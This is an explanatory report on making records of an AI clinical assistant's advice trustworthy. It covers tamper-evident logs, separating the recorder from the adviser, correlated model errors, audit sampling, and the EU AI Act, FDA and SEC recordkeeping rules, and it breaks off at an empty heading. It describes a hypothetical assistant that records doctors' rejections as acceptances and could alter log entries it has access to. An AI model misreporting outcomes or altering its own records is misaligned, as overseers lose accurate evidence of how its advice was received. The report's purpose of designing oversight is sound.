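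### Who could alter the record

Suppose the clinic operates the log and a vendor supplies and updates the assistant. The table shows how the clinic, the vendor, the model or an intruder could make the record wrong.

| Who | What happens | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It writes a false entry | A second account, such as a recording |
| Model | It later changes an entry, having gained access to the log | A hash or snapshot kept elsewhere |
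| Operator | It changes an entry before the next snapshot | A receipt for the original entry, if the doctor has one |
| Operator | It changes or deletes an entry after a snapshot | A witness that asks for proof that the new log extends the old one |
| Operator | It shows different versions to different readers | Witnesses, or readers who compare snapshots |
| Vendor | An update makes future entries less accurate | Comparing entries with recordings from before and after the update |
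| Vendor | It rewrites old entries in a log that it hosts | A witness independent of the vendor |
| Intruder | He forges entries dated before the break-in | Authentication codes made with keys that the machine has erased |

Hashes cannot show that a model update has made the notes less faithful. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose would at least show when the model changed, so the manager would know which months of notes to compare.

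### A false entry stays in the log

A tamper-evident log would preserve July's 108 false acceptances exactly as the assistant wrote them, and the clinic could produce a valid proof for each one. Birkholz and colleagues write that issuers can make false statements, intentionally or not, and that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it. Mih writes that witnessing a log of false records produces "a perfectly witnessed set of false records".

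The proofs could make matters worse if the manager took "verified" to mean "true" and stopped comparing notes with recordings. Mih and Toraman both forbid users of their formats from presenting a log as evidence that its contents are accurate. But the software can't enforce this rule, so a vendor could still advertise "tamper-proof clinical notes" to people who will misunderstand the phrase.

A log still makes a false entry more useful to an investigator, because it fixes the wording before anyone knows which consultations will matter. If a patient sues two years later, the clinic can't quietly change the note to suit its defence. If a doctor finds an error, the clinic can add a correction but can't remove the original, so a court can see what her colleagues were reading before the correction. Anyone who calculates the acceptance rate must then use the corrected entry and count the suggestion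 only once.

### A missing entry leaves no trace

The log also can't reveal an event that nobody entered. If the assistant again leaves out 50 rejected suggestions, the log has 950 entries, numbered 1 to 950 without a gap, and every proof succeeds. Mih acknowledges that a log can't prove that its owner entered every record, or that the owner doesn't keep another log elsewhere.

Sequence numbers can help reveal missing entries, but only if something other than the recorder assigns them before the doctor responds. If the recorder numbered entries as it wrote them, an omitted entry would leave no gap. Businesses use pre-numbered receipts so that an employee who destroys one has to explain the missing number. In the clinic, the software that displays suggestions could number each one as it appears on the screen. Of the 1,000 numbers, 50 would then have no response in the log.

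A count from another system can also reveal that an entry is missing, but matching totals don't prove that the log is complete. If the recorder omits one rejection and enters one acceptance twice, the total is still 1,000. To catch this, the clinic has to match each suggestion with its own entry. Even then, a gap shows only that a response is missing, and the clinic needs another source to learn what the doctor decided.

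SCITT partly addresses omissions by advising readers not to accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust. If a pharmacy followed this advice and refused any prescription whose record had no receipt, the clinic would have a strong reason to log every accepted suggestion that led to a prescription. But a rejected suggestion produces no prescription, so the pharmacy would never ask for its receipt, and the clinic would not have this reason to log it.

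Crosby and Wallach devised a way to prove that a list taken from a log is complete. Their software gives each entry labels, such as "important", and marks every branch of the tree that contains an entry with that label. The software hashes these marks too, so the operator can't remove one unnoticed. The manager could therefore ask for every entry labelled as a rejection and be sure that the clinic hadn't held any back. For July, she would receive 206 entries. Doctors had actually rejected 300 suggestions, but the assistant had labelled 108 of those as acceptances and 14 acceptances as rejections.

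### Deleting personal data

A tamper-evident log seems to conflict with privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions that include data an organisation is legally required to keep. If the clinic grants a patient's request to erase a conversation, removing the entry from a hash chain would make the rest impossible to verify in the usual way.

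The usual solution is to keep the conversation in ordinary storage and put only its hash in the log. The clinic can then delete the conversation and leave the hash, and all the later proofs still work. Mih's design and SCITT services that store only hashes both rely on this.

A hash can still reveal what the clinic deleted if the original text is easy to guess. Suppose each entry consists of a patient number and either "accepted" or "rejected". A clinic with 10,000 patients has only 20,000 possible entries. Anyone with a list of the patient numbers could hash all 20,000 entries in well under a second and see which one matches the hash in the log.

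Toraman's draft therefore allows a keyed hash, which nobody can recalculate without a secret key. The key belongs to a whole organisation, so a clinic that kept it could still test guesses about a conversation after deleting it. The clinic could prevent this by using a different random key for each entry and destroying that key along with the conversation. The time of an entry may also identify a patient if the clinic had only one appointment then. Storing hashes doesn't automatically settle whether the remaining data is legally personal, because that can depend on whether somebody could link it to the patient.

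Deletion also makes the log less useful as evidence. After the clinic deletes a conversation, the manager can confirm that a record with a particular hash once existed, but not what the record contained. A clinic that wanted to hide false acceptances could delete the recordings and cite privacy, and the log would still be valid. Requiring the clinic to log every deletion, with the reason and the approver's name, would make this harder.

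Crosby and Wallach also offer a way to prove that an operator deleted only what an agreed rule allowed. In one test, they simulated deleting every event except those from one computer. This removed 98 per cent of the events, but an auditor could still verify that the log contained everything the rule required. After deleting a whole stretch of the log, however, the operator can no longer produce proofs for snapshots taken during that stretch, so auditors have to finish checking those snapshots before the deletion.

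## Separating the recorder from the adviser

A tamper-evident log would preserve July's 108 false acceptances, so the hypothetical clinic also has to change how it writes or checks entries. It could move some or all of the recording away from the assistant that gives the advice. The table compares five ways to do this, using the example of the doctor who answered "Yes, if the kidney test is normal" when the assistant suggested metformin.

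| Design | Entry for her answer | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software logs the response as it happens | "Accepted, 10.42" | A model's mistakes in recording a plain yes or no | The condition is lost unless she types it somewhere |
| She states her answer before any summary exists | "Yes, if the kidney test is normal" | Summaries that drop or change the condition | Her time |
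| She signs the exact text | A fixed sentence with her signature | Disputes over what she approved | She may sign without reading |
| Another organisation holds the record | Whatever the clinic sends it | Later changes by the clinic or the vendor | A second store of patient data |
| A different model writes or checks the note | "Agreed to start metformin", if it makes the same mistake | Any bias towards the adviser's own suggestion | Errors that the two models share |

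### Logging the response as it happens

Hospitals already have a standard way to record how doctors respond to computer advice without using a language model. HL7, which writes standards for exchanging health data, publishes a specification called CDS Hooks. At set points in a doctor's work, the hospital's record system requests advice from a separate service and shows it to her as a card on the screen. The record system then reports back to the service what she did with the card. In the clinic, by contrast, the assistant that advised the doctor also reports to the manager what she did.

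HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback* requires each report to give the outcome as either "accepted" or "overridden", with the time the doctor acted. An acceptance has to identify the suggestions she accepted, and an override reason has to contain a code, a comment or both. There is no value for a card she ignored, though the clinic could still count those by subtracting the number of outcomes it received from the number of cards it showed. A doctor who accepts on a condition has no obvious place to record the condition, because the comment belongs to the override reason.

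Developers use similar software to control AI agents. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a program that checks each action an agent proposes against an organisation's rules, then allows it, denies it or asks a person to approve it. The program records every decision with a number that matches it to the request. As the title suggests, such a system can block any action that has no record. That works well for a prescription, but when a doctor rejects a suggestion there is no action to block. The clinic could instead stop her from closing the consultation until she responds. She might then click whichever button lets her leave, as doctors do with override menus, so the options should include "I didn't look at this".

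The log also needs to show the recommendation the doctor was responding to. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes storing who approved an action, when, and what prompt they saw. If the log contains only "Accepted, 10.42", an investigator can't tell whether the doctor saw a recommendation for 500 milligrams or 850.

### Asking before summarising

The clinic could keep the condition by having the doctor state her answer in her own words before the assistant summarises it. If she sees the summary first, she will probably edit the assistant's sentence instead of writing her own, and she may leave "agreed to start metformin" unchanged because it looks close enough.

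Kadir (2026), in *LearnAdapt Praxis*, describes a working application that follows a similar order, although its purpose is teaching. Adults use it to plan a workplace AI project with help from an AI coach. A learner has to save a first response before asking the coach anything, and the server then locks that response. The application keeps later versions of the plan, the coach's hints and a human teacher's feedback as separate records. It stores each hint with the learner's question and the name of the model that answered it.

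Praxis therefore records what the learner thought before receiving any advice. The clinic could do the same by asking the doctor for her plan before it shows her the assistant's suggestion. If she had planned to recommend a change of diet but then prescribed metformin as the assistant suggested, the record would be evidence that the advice changed her mind. If she had already planned to prescribe metformin, accepting the suggestion would show only that she agreed with it.

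Kadir tested the application with 120 scripted projects, and all 3,990 checks passed. The script tried to overwrite locked responses, consult the coach too early and open other people's projects, and the software blocked every attempt. In 60 of the projects, the script made the coach fail, and the application stored no hint instead of making one up. No learner or teacher took part, so the tests show that a program can enforce this order of steps, but not that people will write a careful first response when they are busy. The developer, who knew the code, also wrote the tests. Praxis does not keep a tamper-evident log.

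In the clinic, the main drawback would be the time required. A sentence that takes 20 seconds adds up to about five and a half hours over 1,000 consultations. The doctor could instead say the sentence aloud for the recording, as police officers in Portage now do with what they see, but somebody would have to keep the audio.

### Signing the exact text

A digital signature on a note can establish which text the doctor approved, but not which sentences she read. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for recording what people do with AI agents' work. In one of its invented examples, an advertising agency's client denies having approved a slogan. The approval contains a hash of the final version and the client's signature, which together tie it to that exact text.

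In another example, financial advisors at a wealth-management firm use an AI assistant to draft recommendations. One advisor reviews a proposal for a client's investments and approves it after cutting the share in emerging markets from 12 to 9 per cent at the client's request. Her signed entry in the log records this reason and the version of the firm's advice rules in force at the time. A credential from the regulator shows that she was qualified to give the advice, and an outside transparency service lets others check that nobody has altered the log. After she leaves, a regulator asks whether the firm's controls worked throughout a two-year period. The firm can list her approvals under each version of the rules without piecing them together from emails.

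As printed, however, the sample entry would lead anyone counting approvals to conclude that the financial advisor had accepted the assistant's advice unchanged. She changed the proposal, but her entry is recorded as an approval of the original, and the cut to 9 per cent appears only in her written reason. CHAP has a separate type of entry, called an override, for a person who approves a modified version of an agent's work.

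An override in CHAP stores the exact edits and the person's reason for them. It can also indicate whether the person refined the agent's decision or replaced it with a different one. In a legal example, a partner doubles a liability cap from 12 to 24 months' fees and marks this as a different decision. The clinic could use the same labels to distinguish lowering the dose of metformin from prescribing another drug. The doctor would have to choose the label herself, because otherwise the assistant would again be judging how well its own advice was received.

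CHAP is still a draft, and these examples are illustrations, not results from real firms. The protocol also relies on a central service to accept messages and add them to the log. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that users have to trust this service, although signatures and outside checks can make it harder to alter the log unnoticed.

Putting everything in one log can also remove a useful warning. In another CHAP example, an online platform keeps three sets of records of its moderation decisions, and they "don't quite agree". CHAP replaces them with a single chain. This would save staff a lot of work, but the disagreements may have been the only sign that one of the three was wrong. The platform should find out why they differed before it discards two of them.

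### Giving the record to somebody else

A doctor's signature doesn't help if the clinic loses or withholds the entry, so the clinic could have another organisation hold the record. Like a tamper-evident log, this protects only against later changes, unless the other organisation sees the event itself.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends emails. The agent's own log shows three messages, while a mail gateway run by another team shows four. An auditor who compares the two records in both directions can find messages the agent left out and messages it claimed to send but didn't. The gateway is useful because every email has to pass through it, whatever the agent writes in its log.

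The paper also explains why an approval is harder to verify if only the audited party recorded it. The records could be exactly the same whether or not anyone approved the action, so an auditor can't tell from them which happened. Similarly, the clinic's notes could read "doctor agreed" whether the doctor said yes or no. To find out which, the outside organisation would need to receive the button press or the recording directly from the consulting room.

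An outside party that kept the recordings would hold sensitive information about patients and staff. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log can be a high-value target for attackers because it may contain personal data and details of people's access rights. A small clinic might reasonably keep the recordings itself and send outsiders only hashes of them.

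### Why a second model may add little

Having another vendor's model write or check the notes should at least remove any self-attribution bias, because that model didn't give the advice. But it may still misread the same answers that the advising model misreads.

Suppose each of two models has a chance *p* of recording a rejection as an acceptance, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one model's error tells us nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always make errors together. The chance that both get a rejection wrong is:

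P(both wrong) = p² + ρ p(1 − p)

The clinic has 200 rejections in a typical month. If *p* is 10 per cent, each model gets 20 of them wrong. If their errors are independent, both models would be wrong about only two, so the second would catch 18 of the first one's 20 mistakes. With a correlation of 0.44, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5 per cent. Both would then be wrong about roughly 10 rejections, so the second would catch only about half of the first one's mistakes.

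The figure of 0.44 is derived from an experiment by Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Because the models shared so many mistakes, the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, rounded this to two votes and calculated that it implied a correlation of about 0.44. Kohli's direct measurement was slightly lower, at 0.39.

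Kohli's models are old, but newer models also share many of their mistakes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured 15 models that were current in June, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. The last two columns of the table apply the correlations from these papers to the clinic's example, where each model gets 10 per cent of rejections wrong.

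| Test | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | First model's errors caught, same family | First model's errors caught, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 42% | 49% |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 54% | 56% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 | 58% | 67% |

Switching to a model from another family helps, but the result still falls far short of the 90 per cent that independent errors would give. None of these tests involved recording what a doctor said, so the clinic would have to measure its own pair of models. The two models' errors could be more correlated there if both worked from the same faulty transcript.

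Agreement between models can also look more convincing than it should. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent.

The accuracy of the second model may matter more than who made it. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families only slightly reduced how often both accepted a false claim, from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. They also point out that two models can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. If the clinic's checker got only 2 per cent of rejections wrong, it would make four mistakes a month. Even if the recorder made the same four, the checker would catch the other 16 of the recorder's 20 mistakes.

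Gorbett and colleagues suggest an easy way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The clinic could ask both models separately whether "the doctor accepted the suggestion" and whether "the doctor did not accept the suggestion". A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that this method exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the false claims that both models had accepted. It missed the rest because both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

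### Independent programmers make the same mistakes

Some errors are common-cause errors, which two checkers both make because they share a component, such as a model or transcript. But checkers can also make the same mistakes when they share nothing. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Engineers had hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write versions of the same program and using the majority's output. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each student worked alone from the same specification and was told not to discuss it. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million test cases and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

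The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them passed more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, several students remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees.

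Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one fairly small program and might not apply to others. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people get them wrong. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent such failures. "Let's leave that for now" may be one of these hard cases, which models from different companies would misread for the same reason a tired colleague would.

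A second check can slightly raise the error rate among accepted notes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite Taiko Toeda's analysis of a checker that misses every error the first one missed and also rejects some good items. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 notes that pass the first check are false. If the second checker accepts all 50 and rejects 100 sound notes, 50 of the remaining 900 are false, and the error rate rises from 5 to 5.6 per cent.

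People can be more useful second checkers than models because their mistakes overlap less. By Kohli's measure, human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. A person who listens to the recording also avoids mistakes in the transcript.

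### Grading a check's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that "independent" is too vague to describe an audit, and propose grading three aspects of independence from 0 to 3. The first grade depends on who controls the auditor. An AI system that reviews itself gets 0, and an auditor appointed and paid by a third party, with a right of access, gets 3. The second depends on how many components the auditor shares with the system it audits, including the model, the software tools and the hosting. The third depends on who could have altered the evidence undetected. An agent's own account gets 0, an ordinary log held by its provider gets 1, and records confirmed by outside witnesses get 2. Those records get 3 if protected hardware also verifies which software produced them.

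The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades for control, components and evidence, because an auditor who is strong on two of these can still be misled through the third. If the clinic hired an outside firm that ran the same model over the assistant's own notes, the firm would get 2 for control but 0 for components and evidence, so the overall grade would be 0, the same as if the assistant had checked itself.

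In a worked example of the scheme, a company's internal team audits a purchasing agent using the provider's logs and a second agent from the same model family. The example assumes that 90 per cent of the first agent's misses have a cause that would also make the second agent miss the fault. The second agent would catch nearly all of the rest, or 9.9 per cent of the total. If the internal team reports 60 per cent of what the second agent finds, as the example also assumes, the audit would catch and report 5.9 per cent of the missed faults (9.9 per cent × 0.6).

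This applies to only two of the four types of fault considered, such as a duplicate invoice with altered payment details. The audit would miss the other two, which include an operator rewriting the log, because ordinary provider logs would contain no trace of them.

The 5.9 per cent figure follows from parameters that Ghanem and Al-Bander declared, not from measurements of a real audit. When they varied the two main assumptions, the result ranged from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. Their conclusion that an auditor would fail to find a rewritten log is more robust, since it doesn't depend on either of those assumptions. However, it does assume that the logs are the only evidence, and an auditor who also telephoned suppliers might do better.

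In the model, changing the auditor's employer may also help less than changing its components. An outside firm using the same model family, with well-protected records, would find and report 8.9 per cent of the missed faults in the worst case. An internal team with different components and the best evidence would manage 51.6 per cent, or 30.6 per cent under a more cautious assumption about those components. Yet the internal team would fail the paper's provisional minimum grades for high-risk systems because it isn't external. The paper acknowledges this problem and advises readers to look at all three grades instead of relying on the lowest. For the clinic, hiring a consultant would therefore be a poor substitute for keeping the recordings.

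### Checking a sample

The clinic can probably discover July's problem by checking a small random sample of notes. The assistant recorded 794 acceptances that month, of which 108, or 13.6 per cent, were false. If the manager picks 21 at random and has somebody compare each with a source the assistant didn't write, the chance that all 21 are correct is about 0.864²¹, or 5 per cent. She therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false acceptance.

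Finding one false acceptance wouldn't prove that anything had changed. January's notes contained 10 among 794, so a sample of 21 from that month would include at least one almost a quarter of the time. A sample of 50 distinguishes the two months much better, because it would contain on average about seven false acceptances in July but fewer than one in January. If the manager investigated whenever she found three or more, she would investigate a month like July about 98 per cent of the time and a month like January about 2 per cent.

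Fifty notes give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If seven were false, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26 per cent. To correct the acceptance rate, she would also need to sample the 206 recorded rejections, because some of them were really acceptances. Suppose she finds that seven of 50 acceptances and three of 50 rejections are wrong. Her estimate of true acceptances is then 794 × 0.86 + 206 × 0.06, or about 695. The real number was 700, so even this small check would give a much closer figure than the report did.

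The result depends on how she chooses and checks the sample. Someone other than the vendor should pick the notes only after they are final, so that nobody can take extra care with the ones she will check. She should also sample from the list of suggestions that appeared on screen, because a sample of notes can't include suggestions the assistant left out of them. The person who listens to a recording should decide what the doctor meant before reading the note, since radiologists who saw an AI's answer first tended to follow it. The listener must be allowed to answer "unclear", or they will have to guess as the assistant did.

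The recording also has to be complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a survey of public web addresses in which 74 responses stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most the software would read. A hash of such a response is valid, but it covers only the part the software read. Similarly, a recording that stops before the doctor answers could pass every test for tampering and still be useless for this check.

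If the software notes when each suggestion appeared, the listener can go straight to that point in the recording. Checking 100 recordings a month at three minutes each would take five hours, slightly less than having doctors add a sentence to all 1,000 consultations. If the clinic keeps no recordings, the manager could ask doctors about five randomly chosen suggestions each working day, while they still remember what they decided. Asking them would also cover decisions they never spoke aloud.

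### The case for one system

One advantage of having the same system advise and keep the record is context. If the doctor looks at two suggestions on the screen and says "yes, the second one", a recorder with only the audio can't identify which drug she chose. The assistant that displayed the list can. It can also record which blood test it relied on and what dose it recommended.

Separate systems have to share this information, and each transfer can introduce mistakes. A second recorder with its own microphone and speech recognition would produce a second imperfect transcript, and somebody would have to resolve the differences. The clinic would also pay for another product, another security review and more staff training. A small practice might do better to spend that money on giving its doctors time to read their notes.

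More recording also means more surveillance of staff. Shi and DiFranzo cite research that found record-keeping for accountability can change how people work, make them worry about being watched and provoke resistance. A log of every click and override would let a manager rank doctors by how often they reject the assistant's advice. Doctors who knew this might accept suggestions they disagreed with and then ignore them, which would make the log less accurate. Shi and DiFranzo also warn that people who are constantly asked for approval can start giving it without thinking.

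The case for separation also rests partly on the assumption that an AI system is biased when it records its own advice, which nobody seems to have measured. If it isn't, replacing the recorder with an equally accurate model from another company would cost money without improving the record.

Compensating controls are therefore enough in many cases. A meeting assistant that suggests a date and then writes the minutes can safely do both jobs if participants read the minutes promptly and can easily correct them. The clinic could keep one system for most of its notes if it saved recordings long enough for monthly checks and had someone other than the vendor choose the sample. Using one system would be much harder to justify if the vendor's fee depended on the acceptance rate, or if developers trained the next version on unchecked notes.

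A monthly sample is also too slow to protect a particular patient. A colleague might read "agreed to start metformin" the next morning, weeks before anyone checks that note, and the note probably won't be in the sample at all. For suggestions like this, the clinic should record the doctor's answer separately when she gives it and put her exact words in the prescription. The assistant can still write the rest of the note.

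## What laws and standards require of the record

The manager of the hypothetical clinic would want to know whether any law requires her to keep recordings and check samples. She can check whether each rule requires a log, protects the log from change, and requires someone other than the adviser to keep it. Several of the rules below require a log, and some protect it well, but none requires an independent keeper, and few cover what the person did with the advice.

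### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include some AI used in hiring, education, border control and products such as medical devices. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. The vendor is the provider and the clinic is the deployer. The clinic's assistant would probably be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment, but a tool that only drafted notes might not be.

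Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logged events must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. A log of when each suggestion appeared and which version of the assistant made it would clearly serve these purposes. It is less clear whether the log must include the doctor's response, because the article doesn't mention responses, though a regulator could argue that monitoring an adviser properly requires knowing how often people reject its advice. The article also leaves open whether a language model may compose the log.

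The requirements are more specific for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. For these systems, the log must identify the people who verified the results, because Article 14 of the amended Act bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it (reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

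The two-person check is a form of separation of duties, and it shows that lawmakers can require a log to cover human review. The log must identify both reviewers but need not record their verdicts, so if one of them rejects a match, the log might not show which one.

For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers disregard, override or reverse the system's output and helps them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The doctor must therefore be able to refuse the assistant's suggestion of metformin, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to record her refusal.

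Articles 19 and 26 require the vendor and the clinic each to keep automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor will probably control the log and so keep the evidence about its own product. The vendor's instructions must describe, where relevant, how the clinic can collect, store and interpret the logs. Authorities can demand the logs from the vendor, but they will see only what the vendor kept.

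Keeping the log for six months would be long enough for the manager to check July's figures in October, provided the log contained something to compare with the notes. It might be too short for a patient who sues after two years. The vendor has to keep the system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, so a court could learn how the assistant was supposed to work, but not what it did that day unless another law required keeping the log longer.

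The requirements are weakest on protecting the record from change. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Like AU-9, the NIST control on audit logs, it is aimed at people who aren't authorised to make changes, but the vendor and the clinic both are. Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't require hashes, write-once storage or outside witnesses.

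Two other duties could help the clinic indirectly. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Training on July's false acceptances would be an example of that risk, but a vendor might argue that its assistant doesn't keep learning if each retrained model is released as a new version. Article 26 requires the clinic to monitor the assistant according to the vendor's instructions. If those instructions were to watch the acceptance rate, the manager could follow them exactly and still see the same figure, 794, every month.

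These articles don't explain why the log may stay with the vendor. One likely reason is that the Act covers very different products, from software that sorts job applications to parts of machines, and requiring an outside keeper would be excessive for many of them. Another is probably privacy, because an outside keeper would hold another copy of people's data. The Act lets data protection law change how long the logs are kept.

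### Later dates and unfinished standards

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new deadline is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products covered by safety law.

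If the clinic's assistant is a medical device, it probably belongs to the later group, and the European Commission could still limit some of the requirements that apply to it. The amended Act allows this where product law already gives equal or better protection, and requires the Commission to specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The Commission may limit Article 12 on logging and Article 19 on the vendor's logs, among others, but not Article 26, which covers the clinic's logs.

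Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail that Article 12 leaves out. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and that a European one, prEN 18229-1, had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for the European adoption of the international standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), gave June 2027 as the publication date, which would leave companies about six months before the first deadline.

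CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) also explains that, to save time, a draft with a positive enquiry can skip the formal vote, with any comments held over for the next version. The European standards bodies call this exceptional and temporary. If they used it for the logging standard, an objection raised during the enquiry to vendors being the only keepers of their logs might not be considered until the second edition.

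### Drug companies' records

An older American rule protects records from change much better. It applies to electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires, such as the results of a drug trial or a factory's tests on a batch of tablets, but it wouldn't cover the clinic's ordinary notes. Paragraph (e) of 21 CFR 11.10, reproduced in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail to "independently record the date and time of operator entries" whenever somebody creates, changes or deletes a record.

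Suppose a laboratory technician changes a tablet's measured purity from 97.8 to 98.2 per cent. The system must record when she did it without relying on her to report it. It must also keep the original 97.8, because "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information". The company must keep this audit trail for at least as long as the record itself, and the FDA may review and copy it.

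If the same rule covered the clinic and treated the assistant's draft as a record, a doctor could correct "agreed to start metformin" but couldn't erase it. Every saved version would survive, whereas California's law on police reports, SB 524, preserves only the first draft and the final report. Another paragraph of 11.10 requires systems, where appropriate, to enforce the order of steps. A clinic could use a similar control to make sure the doctor gave her answer before the assistant summarised it.

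The FDA's 1997 rule requires the audit trail to be independent only of the person making the entry. It defines a closed system as one where the people responsible for the records also control access to the system, so under the rule the company holds its own audit trail. That made sense when the main worry was a technician who might alter a result. When a language model writes the entry, it is in the technician's position, so on a natural reading of "independently" it could not also compose the audit trail. The rule's drafters had no reason to consider this case.

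Like a tamper-evident log, such a trail would also preserve a false note exactly as the assistant wrote it.

Companies may also do less than the rule requires. In *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, a post for an association of pharmaceutical engineers, Buta argues that many only log who changed what and when, and that an inspector who looks further soon finds the gaps. This is a practitioner's opinion, and the post gives no count of failed inspections.

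### Brokers and the outside party

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the only regulator covered here that required firms to involve an outsider in their electronic records, and it stopped requiring this in 2022. Until then, its rule 17a-4, which covers the records brokers must preserve, required brokers that kept these records electronically to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. They also had to engage a third party that could access the system and download the records if the broker failed to produce them.

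The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) sets out the arguments over dropping the requirement that broker-dealers give a third party access to their records. The SEC had proposed replacing the third party with a senior officer of the firm. Critics of the requirement called it outdated and argued that giving a third party access to client information "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats".

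NCC Group, a security company, replied that the third party gave brokers a reason to cooperate from the start, because regulators had another way to reach the records. The firm 17a-4, LLC, which provided the service, said that its regular meetings also brought a broker's compliance and technology staff together to check their recordkeeping. The firm had an interest in keeping the requirement, but its point about the meetings is plausible, since someone in London might have questioned Barings' figures sooner if an outsider had kept asking about them.

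The SEC compromised by letting each broker choose. A broker can still designate an outside party, or it can designate an executive who has access to the records, either personally or through a specialist on the staff. The executive may appoint up to two employees as stand-ins and up to three specialists to help, but remains responsible for producing the records.

This change has little effect on whether a record of advice is accurate. Suppose a broker's AI assistant recommends a bond and then records that the client agreed to buy it. The outside party's job was to provide access to that entry. It didn't keep the records or hear the client's answer, so it couldn't tell whether the entry was true. It could still have provided the entry if the broker went bankrupt or refused to hand it over. An executive who has signed an undertaking to the regulator is a weaker safeguard against a firm that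 wants to delay.

The SEC relaxed the storage rule at the same time. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms, explains that brokers may now use ordinary rewritable storage if the system keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every modification and deletion, when it happened and, if applicable, who made it, and must allow the firm to re-create the original. The SEC made the change so that many brokers could use their everyday business systems instead of maintaining a separate archive. It also noted that write-once systems don't have to record every version of a document, so the new option can preserve more history.

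The 2022 rule also deals with cloud companies, which raise a problem the clinic would face if it gave its notes to an outsider. Cloud companies told brokers they couldn't promise to produce records, because the files were often encrypted and only the broker could read them. The SEC answered that a cloud company still has some control, since it can block the broker's access. The SEC now accepts a narrower promise from cloud companies to help regulators as far as they can and not to obstruct them.

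The clinic could protect its patients' privacy with a similar arrangement, in which an outside company holds encrypted notes that it can't read. If only the clinic has the key, though, the company can show that a file hasn't changed but can't open it for a patient whom the clinic refuses to help.

### Feedback on advice to doctors

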